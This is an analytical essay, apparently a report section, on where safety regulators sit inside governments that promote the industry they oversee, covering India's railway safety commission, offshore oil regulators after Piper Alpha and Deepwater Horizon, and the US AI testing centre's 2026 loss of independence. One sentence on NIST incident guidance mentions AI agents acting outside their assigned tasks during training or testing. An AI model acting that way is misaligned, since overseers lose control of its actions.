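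India's railway inspectors once answered to the Railway Board, which ran the state railways. A 1935 British law for governing India called for a separate safety authority, and a committee investigating a serious derailment supported the idea in 1939. In 1941 the government moved the inspectors to the department for posts and aviation. They have stayed with whichever ministry handles aviation, and have been called the Commission of Railway Safety since 1961. Bangladesh's inspectorate also dates from British rule but is attached to the railway ministry.

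The Civil Aviation Ministry gains nothing from opening a railway line early, so it has little reason to pressure the inspectors. But it also has little reason to argue on their behalf, because its main work is the growth of air transport and voters will not blame its minister for a train crash. A railway inspector who needs more staff has to ask that minister. The commission also recruits from the railways. Its current head, Janak Kumar Garg, comes from the railways' service of electrical engineers. Recruiting this way gives the commission expertise that an aviation ministry could not supply, but its inspectors may be judging the work of former colleagues.

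The commission has the most power before a line opens. Under the Railways Act of 1989, no new line may carry passengers until a commissioner has inspected it and reported whether it can open without danger to the public. The same rule covers additional tracks and major diversions. A commissioner can list work that must be done before opening, and the railway has a strong incentive to do it because it cannot run passenger trains on the line without approval.

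Once trains are running, the commission depends much more on persuasion. It can inspect a line and report a danger, but under the Act the central government holds the power to close the line and may delegate it. After a serious accident, a commissioner holds an inquiry and sends recommendations to the Railway Board, which decides whether to accept them. In 2012 an expert committee under the nuclear scientist Anil Kakodkar found that the Board was making the rules, running the trains and regulating safety. The committee recommended a new safety authority, set up by law, with enough power to oversee daily operations, but the government has kept the commission.

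### Balasore and the limits of advice

On 2 June 2023, the Coromandel Express entered a side track near Balasore in Odisha and hit a parked goods train. Another express then struck the wreckage, and almost 300 people died. The commissioner's inquiry found that railway staff had altered the signalling circuits incorrectly, so the signals showed a clear main line while the points sent the train onto the side track. Faulty wiring had caused a similar incident in the same railway zone in May 2022. The inquiry concluded that the accident would not have happened if the railway had taken corrective measures then.

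Balasore closely resembles Ladbroke Grove, because in both cases the track owner had a warning and did not act on it. At Balasore the warning was an earlier incident in the railway's own operations, so the accident does not prove that the Railway Board ignored the commission. But it shows that the power to approve new lines helps little when the danger comes from repairs to an old one.

In 2022, India's national auditor found that the special vehicles that measure track condition had carried out 30% to 100% fewer inspections than required, depending on the zone, and that the railways' own accident inquiries were often late. The audit was mainly about derailments, not the commission, so it doesn't show what share of the commission's advice the railways follow. But it suggests that the railways often failed to follow their own safety rules, which makes it less likely that they would act promptly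 on outside advice that cost money.

After a goods train hit the Kanchanjunga Express in West Bengal in June 2024, the commission called the collision "an accident-in-waiting" and asked the railways to give top priority to Kavach, India's automatic train protection system. Kavach covered only about 2% of the network at the time, and the commission could not make the government pay for it.

Separating inspectors from the track owner was not enough in India, but the power to compel the railways to act would not have been enough by itself either. Britain's inspectors had that power before the Ladbroke Grove crash and did not use it on a signal that drivers had repeatedly passed at red. If India gave its commission more power over daily operations, it would also have to decide who should investigate accidents. Commissioners already approve new lines and then hold the inquiry if a train crashes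 on one, and with more power to give orders, they would investigate their own decisions more often.

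## Offshore safety inspectors moved out of energy and leasing departments

A government that owns the seabed earns money when oil companies drill there, so an offshore inspector who stops a rig can reduce that income. Britain moved its inspectors out of the energy department in 1991, and Norway gave its inspectors a separate authority in 2004. The United States divided seabed leasing, safety and revenue collection among three bodies after a disaster in 2010, then put leasing and safety back together in July 2026.

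### Piper Alpha and the safety case

On 6 July 1988, workers on Piper Alpha, a platform in the British North Sea, restarted a pump without knowing that colleagues had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas escaped and exploded. Neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil into connected pipelines, which fed the fire, and 167 people died.

Britain's Department of Energy inspected offshore platforms for safety, but it also licensed oil fields and wanted them to produce. One of its inspectors visited Piper Alpha a few weeks before the 1988 explosion and missed serious weaknesses that the public inquiry later found. Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry, concluded in 1990 that the department's inspections were too superficial to test whether a platform was safe, and he recommended giving the job to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). Ministers accepted all 106 of his recommendations, and HSE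 took over in April 1991.

A government committee had considered the same move in 1980. The majority wanted to leave the inspectors in the Department of Energy, while two trade unionists preferred HSE. Cullen agreed with the trade unionists, but as much because of HSE's methods as because of any conflict of interest. He wanted every offshore operator to write a safety case, much as HSE already required of dangerous chemical plants, and HSE would have to accept it before the platform could run.

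Under the old system, inspectors mostly checked equipment against detailed rules, so a company that met every rule had little reason to look for dangers the rules didn't cover. With a safety case, the company has to find the dangers itself. The inspector then has to judge whether the company's argument is sound, which takes more expertise than working through a checklist.

Britain has had no platform disaster on the same scale since. In its *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 4* (2016), the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, treats the British reform and the creation of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as precedents for separating safety from resource development. But Britain changed the inspectors' placement and their methods at about the same time, so its record can't show how much the move itself achieved.

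### Norway's smaller step

Norway separated offshore safety regulation from resource management without a recent disaster. Its petroleum directorate, founded in 1972, managed oil and gas fields and regulated their safety, but the resource staff answered to the petroleum ministry and the safety staff to the ministry responsible for labour. Norway kept both tasks in one directorate even after a floating rig, the *Alexander L. Kielland*, capsized in 1980 and killed 123 people.

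In January 2004 Norway's government turned the safety staff into a separate Petroleum Safety Authority. The staff answered to the labour ministry both before and after the change, and the labour minister did not have to promote oil. In 2019 the national auditor criticised the authority for making too little use of its stronger powers when companies failed to correct known problems.

### The Minerals Management Service

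The American regulator had a much wider range of tasks. The Interior Department created the Minerals Management Service (MMS) in 1982 to auction leases on the federal seabed, approve drilling plans, inspect rigs and collect royalties, the government's share of the value of the oil and gas. It also collected royalties from federal land onshore. Carrigan's *Reform in Real Time* puts its staff at roughly 1,600 before its breakup. The agency paid out a record $23 billion or so in revenue in the 2008 fiscal year, when oil prices peaked, and less than half as much the year after.

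MMS kept its revenue staff in Lakewood, Colorado, far from the rest of the agency, but its leasing staff and rig inspectors worked together in offices near the Gulf of Mexico.

### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas burst out of BP's Macondo well in the Gulf and destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. Eleven workers died, and about 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped before engineers capped the well in July. That was more than 40 times as much oil as all drilling in federal waters had spilled in the previous 35 years.

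President Obama appointed the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which blamed the blowout on mistakes by BP, its cement contractor Halliburton and the rig's owner, Transocean. The commission listed nine decisions that had increased the risk, seven of which saved time. The Minerals Management Service (MMS) had approved one of the other two decisions, which was to place a cement plug unusually deep in the well.

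MMS's rules also left many safety decisions to the companies. The crew misread a pressure test that should have warned them the well was not sealed. MMS did not require that test or specify how to do it, and it had no detailed rules on testing cement, according to the commission's text in *Here's the section from the National Commission report on the MMS failure* (2011).

The commission thought the agency's mix of tasks was part of the explanation. A 1978 law required the government to develop offshore oil quickly and also to protect people and the environment. MMS had no clear guidance on how to balance the two, and demand for lease revenue and faster permits pushed it towards development. The commission wrote that MMS had a "built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling" from its creation, as quoted in Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*. The commission's co-chairman, Bob Graham, said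 the conflict had "consistently led to revenue trumping safety", according to ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions*.

The commission supported this by citing rules that MMS had failed to issue. Under several administrations, MMS tried to make companies adopt a formal safety management system, but the industry objected and MMS did not require one until September 2010. MMS also proposed that companies report more incidents, but dropped the idea after the White House budget office agreed with the industry that it would cost too much. The United States had the highest reported death rate in offshore drilling among its international peers but the lowest reported injury rate, which suggests that companies left many injuries unreported.

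Over about twenty years, the budget for leasing, environmental work and regulation also shrank or stayed flat while deepwater production in the Gulf grew rapidly.

### Carrigan's dissent

Christopher Carrigan found that regulators with other tasks perform worse on average, but he does not think MMS's combination of tasks explains the spill. He points out that many people thought combining them was sensible in 1982. Until then, the US Geological Survey had collected royalties, and a commission estimated that it was losing hundreds of millions of dollars a year. A second agency handled offshore lease sales, and a House committee complained of "neglect, duplication, and turf wars" between the two. The congressional auditor wanted even more consolidation than the department carried out.

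Little planning seems to have gone into combining revenue collection and regulation at the Minerals Management Service (MMS). According to The Washington Post's *How MMS's partnership with industry led to failure*, the commission on royalties wanted a new agency mainly to collect revenue, and Interior Secretary James Watt added regulation of the industry. William Bettenberg, an early director of MMS, recalled leaving work on a Friday and learning on Monday that Watt was giving the agency oversight of offshore drilling.

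Carrigan next argues that MMS had already separated revenue from safety internally. Revenue collection should have done well if it had crowded out safety, but between 1986 and 2009 the congressional auditor wrote 34 reports on MMS's revenue collection and only seven on its offshore management, and many of them were critical. The revenue staff even had trouble getting production data from their colleagues in the Gulf.

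The agency's worst scandal was also in its revenue division. In 2008 Interior's inspector general reported that employees of a programme that took royalties in oil and gas instead of cash had accepted gifts from companies and, in two cases, had sexual relationships with industry contacts. These employees did not inspect rigs. In May 2010 the inspector general reported that some inspectors in Louisiana had accepted sports tickets and hunting trips from companies, but the presidential commission's chief counsel found no evidence that ethical lapses contributed to the blowout.

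Carrigan puts more weight on politics. In 1995 Congress waived royalties on many new deepwater leases, and record lease sales followed in 1997 and 1998. A 2006 law required MMS to offer 8.3 million more acres within a year. President Bush opened most of the remaining federal seabed to exploration in 2008, and President Obama announced an expansion of offshore drilling three weeks before the explosion. Public opinion had also shifted toward drilling. In a March 2010 Gallup poll, people who prioritized energy production outnumbered those who prioritized the environment by seven percentage points, after trailing them by 16 in 2001.

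Congress also stopped asking about safety. Carrigan counted the hearings at which staff of MMS or its successors testified, leaving out those on the budget:

| Period | Hearings | On regulation | On the environment | On revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982–1995 | 77 | 22 | 41 | 24 |
| 1996–2009 | 41 | 1 | 13 | 20 |
| 2010 | 14 | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| 2011 | 12 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| 2012 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

(Some hearings covered several subjects, and others dealt only with exploration or leasing.)

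### Testing the dissent

The commission's own evidence supports much of this. The commission blamed MMS for the weak rules, but it also blamed the industry and politicians who had resisted stronger oversight. MMS's staff had tried to issue the safety-management rule, which we would not expect from an agency that had lost interest in safety. The royalty waiver is also hard to explain if revenue was the government's main aim, because Congress gave up money to get more drilling.

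Carrigan answers Graham's complaint about revenue more convincingly than he answers the commission's wider complaint about promoting development. The distance between Colorado and the Gulf separated revenue collectors from inspectors, but the inspectors worked in the same programme as the people whose job was to lease the seabed and get it developed. Carrigan describes that programme as tightly knit.

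He also reads too much into Congress's silence. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011) reports his argument that if revenue collection had been undermining regulation, congressional oversight would probably have revealed it. But in 14 years Congress held only one hearing that dealt substantially with regulation, and that hearing was mostly about drilling on land. Congress wanted more drilling, so it had little reason to look for the problem.

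The two explanations are compatible, since the commission thought the mix of tasks made MMS more vulnerable to outside pressure. The disagreement is over whether a separate regulator would have resisted that pressure. A separate bureau inside Interior would have faced the same budget office and industry lobbying. An independent commission might have done better on incident reporting, because such commissions did not then need White House clearance for their rules, but it would still have depended on Congress for money.

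### Three bodies under one secretary

In May 2010, a month after the Deepwater Horizon explosion, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the Minerals Management Service (MMS) to be broken up. The revenue staff became the Office of Natural Resources Revenue that October. The rest stayed together for another year under a temporary name, then split into the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM), which leased the seabed and reviewed environmental effects, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), which inspected rigs.

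The heads of BOEM and BSEE reported to the same assistant secretary, the revenue office reported to another, and both assistant secretaries reported to the Interior Secretary. The presidential commission considered this an improvement but not enough. It wanted an independent safety agency with its own founding law, funded by industry fees. The agency would stay within Interior so that it could coordinate with the leasing staff. Its director would have an engineering or technical background and a fixed term of five or six years. Congress did not create such an agency.

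Carrigan calls the breakup largely symbolic. He cites a 2012 review by the congressional auditor, which found that BOEM and BSEE shared a computer system and an office in New Orleans. One official said staff could still "walk down the hall" to settle problems. The team planning the split had identified 49 ways the two bureaus depended on each other. But each bureau had its own director and budget, so a disagreement between leasing and safety could now reach the assistant secretary.

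The timing of the reforms also suggests that the separation mattered less than the attention to safety. The government stopped new deepwater drilling in May 2010 and did not approve another deepwater well until February 2011. In October 2010 it issued stricter rules on well design and blowout equipment, along with the safety-management rule that MMS had failed to get adopted. Leasing and safety were still in one organisation throughout this period. The Obama administration also asked for $91 million in extra funding, $25 million of it from higher inspection fees.

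Attention to the spill soon faded. By March 2011, Gallup's respondents favoured energy production over the environment by nine points, a wider margin than before the spill. In January 2012, Obama announced that he would open more than 75% of the country's potential offshore oil and gas resources. BSEE still issued another safety-management rule in 2013, which let any worker stop a dangerous operation.

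### What auditors found at the new bureau

Many of the weaknesses BSEE inherited persisted after it became a separate agency. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office found that BSEE had made limited progress on long-standing problems with investigations, environmental compliance and enforcement.

GAO's *Offshore Oil and Gas*, from November 2026, covers plans for responding to spills. BSEE's rules for these plans date from 1997. BSEE began updating them soon after it was created in 2011, but in May 2026 a draft that included lessons from Deepwater Horizon was still stalled inside the Interior Department. Although BSEE could write the rule without the leasing bureau, it still needed the department's approval to issue it.

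The bureau was also doing less to check that companies were ready for a spill. It met its target for the most valuable type of unannounced spill exercise only once in seven years, and its total number of checks has fallen since 2019. BSEE officials blamed a smaller staff, among other reasons, but also said there were fewer spill plans to oversee. Some of the decline may therefore be harmless, but fewer plans would not explain why the bureau missed targets it had already lowered.

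### Leasing and safety recombined

Leasing and safety are no longer separate. In April 2026 Interior Secretary Doug Burgum announced that he would merge BOEM and BSEE, and on 10 July he signed the order creating the Marine Minerals Administration. The revenue office remains separate.

Burgum's reasons for the merger, given in the Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, are that the two bureaus duplicated managers and computer systems and that their staff already shared offices in several cities. According to the order, the merger will also help advance the administration's "energy dominance" priorities. The order keeps the existing safety rules in force and requires the new body to expand its inspection programme.

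Burgum's order also argues that reviews of Deepwater Horizon blamed mainly the companies, not MMS's organisation, which is only partly right. The presidential commission traced the immediate causes to the companies, but it also concluded that MMS's mixed responsibilities had weakened the agency, and it asked for more separation than Salazar had introduced.

Offshore companies welcomed the merger. Their trade association said two overlapping agencies could cause delays and inconsistent decisions (Newsday, 2026), while an environmental group called the merger a "handout to the oil industry". Senior Democrats asked the congressional auditor to investigate whether Interior was "collapsing the firewall" between development and safety (Northey and Stevenson, 2026, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*). Former investigators of the old regulator warned of trouble for safety oversight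 (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*).

Carrigan wrote in *Reform in Real Time* that the breakup had left open the possibility of merging the agencies once public concern faded. If he is right that the split changed little, the merger may change little too. But when an inspector's demands threaten a leasing schedule, one director can now settle the dispute inside the agency. Before the merger, two directors would have had to agree or take it to the assistant secretary.

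The change was also easy to make because Salazar had created the bureaus by a secretary's order, and Burgum needed only another order to merge them. The commission had asked Congress to put the new structure into law so that it would last. The House passed a bill to do so in July 2010, but it never became law.

By November the new agency had completed its first seabed mining lease sale, according to The Maritime Executive's *Trump Administration Auctions Deep Sea Mining Areas at 20 Cents Per Acre* (2026). Its director has until April 2027 to settle the lines of authority for safety enforcement and until July 2027 to report on what the agency has done to improve inspections.

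## The US AI testing centre between the Commerce Department and the White House

Interior secretaries could split and merge the offshore regulators by order because no statute fixed their structure. No statute protects the federal government's main AI testing body either. It has stayed in the Commerce Department since 2023, but the Trump administration has renamed it twice, rewritten its mission and, in 2026, moved much of the responsibility for directing it to the White House.

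### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at President Biden's direction, as Mitchell notes in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). It put the institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency that writes technical standards and regulates almost nothing. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their major new models before and after release. By the end of that year, the institute and its British counterpart had jointly published test results for models from both companies.

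President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, but the institute survived. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and said they would no longer limit innovators. A week earlier, he had said that people want somewhere to ask whether a model is safe, but that "we're not going to regulate it" (ETCentric, *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). NIST (2025) announced that the centre would remain within the agency.

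The centre's mission, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to be the AI industry's main point of contact in government. Its staff write voluntary guidelines, test models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and assess foreign systems. They also represent the United States abroad in opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies". The word "safety" does not appear in the list of tasks. The mission resembles a dual mandate, but the department wrote it rather than Congress, and the centre has no rules to enforce.

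On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). By mid-October the centre had its present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

### A small tester in a department that promotes industry

Formally, the centre's director reports to the director of NIST, who reports to the Commerce Secretary, who reports to the president. No statute created the centre, sets its tasks or protects its director, though members of Congress have proposed bills that would.

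MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works with NIST, says the agency's purpose is to promote "U.S. innovation and industrial competitiveness". The Commerce Department also promotes American exports and subsidises chip-making. Recent announcements listed by NIST include $874 million in planned incentives under the CHIPS and Science Act and a $500 million award to SandboxAQ, an AI and quantum technology company.

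The testing centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its UK counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). The SandboxAQ award alone equals fifty years of the centre's funding. If a tester costs $250,000 a year in salary and overheads, $10 million pays for forty testers and leaves nothing for computing.

Commerce could not have given the chip money to the testers, because Congress provided it for another purpose. But the comparison suggests which work the department's leaders spend their time on. They can announce a new factory with a figure attached, but they have little to announce when a test finds nothing alarming.

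The centre can test unreleased models only with the developer's agreement. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements that allow testing before and after release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The government also renegotiated the older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect Lutnick's directions and the president's AI plan.

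NIST's lack of regulatory power probably helps the centre get access to unfinished models, since a company risks less by showing them to people who can't punish it. But it also makes the centre depend on companies' goodwill. A developer that dislikes the centre's findings could stop sharing its models, whereas the National Transportation Safety Board can investigate a crash whether or not the airline liked its last report.

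### Two directors in four months

In April 2026 the administration picked Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to run the centre and dropped him within days. Accounts differ on whether he had started. Mitchell's headline described a change of plan, while Axios said he was reportedly pushed out after four days. The White House had realised that he used to work for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post account cited by MeriTalk. The administration was already in a dispute with the company, which it had designated a supply-chain risk earlier in the year after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose".

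Many of the people who know how to test frontier models have worked for a company that builds them. A government may reasonably worry about a former employee testing that company's products, but a ban on all former employees would leave few candidates. If the White House objected only to Anthropic, it was not protecting the centre from industry influence in general.

Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. He resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026). The Commerce Department told Mitchell that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would become acting director (*SCOOP*, 2026). The centre still had no permanent head in early November. Raman also has to run all of NIST, so the centre has no leader whose only job is to argue for it.

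### Test results the public cannot see

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials had told the centre to stop publishing reports on the models it tested while agencies implemented a new executive order. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who works in the White House. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the Journal's report, says the officials expected internal testing to continue. White House officials had taken over clearance, one of the five channels, while the centre stayed in Commerce.

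Officials worried that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons, and a detailed report on how a model finds software flaws could help an attacker. But the centre could tell the public how capable a model is without describing the methods. The stated reason for not publishing has also weakened. The executive order gave agencies until 1 August to set up a new testing framework, and they finalised one that month, but the Associated Press reported in November that the centre was still not publishing.

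The halt did not cover all of the centre's work. Its website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released a week after the Journal's report. In October the centre issued NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), written with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. It sets out ten voluntary practices for companies whose AI agents act outside their assigned tasks during training or testing, including notifying the government and sharing information publicly. In November the centre asked for comments on draft guidance for evaluating "uplift", which is how much an AI system adds to what people could do without it. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) describes the draft guidance.

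General guidance doesn't embarrass any company, and a critical report on a Chinese model may help American developers compete. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, praised the centre's work on the Chinese developer DeepSeek for helping businesses avoid "unsafe Chinese platforms". Safety conflicts most directly with Commerce's promotional goals when an American model performs badly, and the public is now least likely to see those results. A more innocent explanation for publishing the GLM-5.2 assessment is that anyone can download and test the model, so secrecy would have protected very little.

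### Closer to the White House

Budd's praise came in a letter of 26 June asking the administration to let the centre publish its research where possible. He addressed it to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Lutnick, who was still formally responsible for the centre, received only a copy.

Budd seems to have been right about who was in charge. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that three senior officials from the centre would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited both men six months earlier to help manage the centre. If so, Cairncross was already helping to run it when he told it to stop publishing, and the reporting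 line had begun to change in about April. A White House official said that coordination problems with Commerce had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to where the White House made decisions about AI.

The Associated Press gave a slightly different account on 8 November, citing two former government officials who said the White House arrangement was informal and recent. It is unclear whether this was the October plan put into effect or something looser. In either case, the centre remained part of NIST.

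Critics quoted by the Associated Press fear political appointees could change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, said she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would make such policy. Others think being closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

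The critics have the stronger evidence so far, because a White House official had already stopped the centre from publishing, although this doesn't show that anyone rewrote a result. The White House also wants to promote AI. Trump begins his June order on AI security by refusing to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", so moving the centre away from Commerce does not separate its testers from officials with promotional goals.

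The more hopeful view has some support. If testers find a dangerous ability in a model that a company plans to release next week, they need to reach someone who can telephone its chief executive today, and a request that has to pass through NIST and then Commerce may arrive too late. The October guidance also named the centre alongside two better-known security agencies, though the centre has not yet received more money. The next presidential budget request, due in early 2027, will be a fairer test of that view than the first few weeks of a new arrangement.

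### Testing and stopping power elsewhere

While the centre was losing directors and its freedom to publish, the president gave much of the new work on AI security to other agencies. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2 June 2026), required the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The three agencies had to consult the Commerce Secretary, through NIST's director. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models" and must consult a shorter list of people about that decision, but neither the Commerce Secretary nor NIST's director is on it.

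Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a voluntary scheme could miss dangerous models if developers decline to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow or the review is too short.

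According to people who spoke to the Journal, some officials believed the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. They had a point, since the centre already oversaw a testing group with staff from several departments and the NSA. But involving the NSA also made sense, because it has far more expertise in offensive hacking than a standards agency does and can work with classified information that the centre's unclassified tests can't cover.

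The choice of the Treasury depended more on who had influence with the president. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was worried that Anthropic's Mythos model could harm the financial system, and Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was receptive. It also describes a clash between Bessent and Cairncross. These disputes were among senior officials close to the president, several levels above the centre's director.

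Presidential attention also brought little money to the agencies that gained the new tasks. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order relied on existing funds and that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse it had to set up to coordinate fixes for software flaws. CISA had already lost about a third of its staff, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

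The White House had still not released the new framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit group, sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government that month. Cairncross's office then declined to produce the main documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports.

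### The June shutdown

Less than two weeks after signing an order that disclaimed any power to license AI models, the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security. The company responded by disabling both models for all its customers, as DiMolfetta reports in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (2026). The models were offline for 18 days.

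Export controls restrict which people abroad, or which foreign nationals, may use a technology. The Brennan Center describes this one as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Anthropic may have withdrawn the models from Americans as well because it could not quickly identify its foreign users.

For 18 days, the government put security ahead of growth, and an American company lost sales of its best products because the government thought they were dangerous. It is hard to count this as a success for the testing centre, because it is unclear whether the centre's results influenced the decision. The Commerce Department, which houses the centre, probably had the legal means to act, but the testers could not use those powers themselves. The department normally administers export controls on commercial technology through its Bureau of Industry and Security, which is separate from NIST. The administration's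 motive is also harder to judge because of its earlier dispute with Anthropic, and the public has no test report to compare with the government's explanation.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Responsibility for advising the president also moved. On 4 October, after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with three other officials. Vice President JD Vance and Bessent are also members, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). Reuters describes Clayton's task as coordinating government efforts to keep the United States ahead in the technology, which is a promotional goal as well as a security one. The force has no statutory authority, as Stan points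 out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026).

Trump also asked his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside advisers, for a report on AI's risks. A few days before announcing the force, he had asked companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. Vance used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). By November the administration had not said how it would check whether the companies were keeping to the pact, though the testing centre would be an obvious choice.

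| Body | Testing models | Stopping a release | Advising the president |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | Unclassified tests, if the developer agrees | No power | Formally through NIST and the Commerce Secretary; informally through the White House |
| NSA | Classified tests of cyber abilities; its director decides which models are covered | No power under the June order | Through the defence secretary and the intelligence director |
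| Treasury and CISA | Joint responsibility for the classified tests and the voluntary framework | No power under the June order | Bessent directly; CISA through the homeland security secretary |
| Export-control officials | Not their main task | Can restrict foreign access, which in June took two models offline for everyone | Through their department's secretary |
| Super Intelligence Force | No testing role announced | No statutory power | Directly |

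Different parts of government were therefore responsible for testing, stopping and advising. A tester who found a serious danger would have had to persuade someone in another part of government to act, and that person had no obligation to listen.

### Hosts in California and New York

The two states with the best-known frontier AI laws assigned safety work to agencies that have no duty to promote AI. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which prepares the state for wildfires and earthquakes. The law separated this work from infrastructure development from the start by giving planning for a public computing cluster to the Government Operations Agency.

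New York put a new office in its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, in charge of the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act. Under state law, the department's head must also foster the growth of New York's financial industry, but a strict decision about an AI developer would do banks and insurers little harm.

Neither host had tested frontier models before, so both had to learn about AI from outside their usual work. Emergency planners know how to receive urgent reports and warn other agencies, and bank supervisors know how to question large companies about their risk controls. Their laws rely mainly on what developers tell them. California's emergency office cannot fine anyone itself, since the state attorney general has to sue. The office answers to the governor, so it is as close to a head of government as some people want the federal centre to be,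 but it does not have the federal centre's task of defending the industry abroad.

It is too early to say whether these hosts are stricter, because California's law took effect only in January 2026 and New York's takes effect in January 2027. A federal law overriding state AI laws could also make the question irrelevant, and Axios reports that Ryan Baasch of the White House's National Economic Council has worked toward one.

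### How much placement explains

The centre was part of NIST both in 2024, when it published tests of American models, and in late 2026, when it kept its results secret, so placement alone cannot explain the change. Funding is not a good explanation either, because Congress allowed NIST up to $10 million for the centre in 2024 and its allocation is the same now. Publishing a finished report also costs almost nothing, although a larger budget would let the centre test more models in more depth.

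The lack of a statute mattered more, because Lutnick could change the centre's name and tasks without asking Congress, and Cairncross could stop its reports with an instruction. If the law had required the centre to publish a summary of every completed test within 90 days, with classified details removed, officials who wanted to keep a result secret would have had to classify it, break the law or ask Congress to change it, all harder than giving an instruction. Protecting the director from dismissal would be less certain after *Trump v. Slaughter*.

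The president's preferences explain most of the changes in the centre's direction. The Commerce Department hosted a safety institute under Biden and a centre for innovation under Trump. Within Trump's term, the centre signed agreements with three more developers in May 2026 and then had to stop publishing in June. Placement probably made these changes easier, since a small unit inside NIST had no minister of its own to object and the department had little reason to defend unwelcome findings about American companies.

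Moving the centre out of Commerce might not have prevented the June instruction. The White House now reviews the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's draft rules, even though that agency was created by law and belongs to no department. A standalone AI tester without a legal duty to publish would have been at least as easy to silence.

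## National AI institutes inside technology and industry ministries

The US testing centre is one of several government bodies based on a British model. Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes in November 2023, and Japan followed in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) found that all three were technical bodies inside government that focused on the safety of advanced AI and had no regulatory powers. It also covered four other bodies, including the European Union's AI Office, which does regulate.

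| Country | Body | Host | Host's main economic goal | Power over developers | Funding announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute | Cabinet Office since July 2026; before that, the technology department | Growth and wider use of AI in public services | None | £100m or £400m to 2030 (sources differ) |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute | A technology agency under the industry ministry | A competitive digital industry | None | Unclear |
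| South Korea | AI Safety Institute | A state research institute under the science ministry | Joining the world's top three AI powers | None itself; the ministry enforces the AI law | Unclear |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | Innovation ministry | Business growth and innovation | None | C$50m |
| Australia | AI Safety Institute | Industry department | Industrial growth | None | A$29.9m |
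| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute | Electronics and IT ministry | A domestic AI industry | None | Part of the IndiaAI Mission |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre | A university, backed by the government's digital agency | Growth of the digital economy | None | $37m in 2022 |

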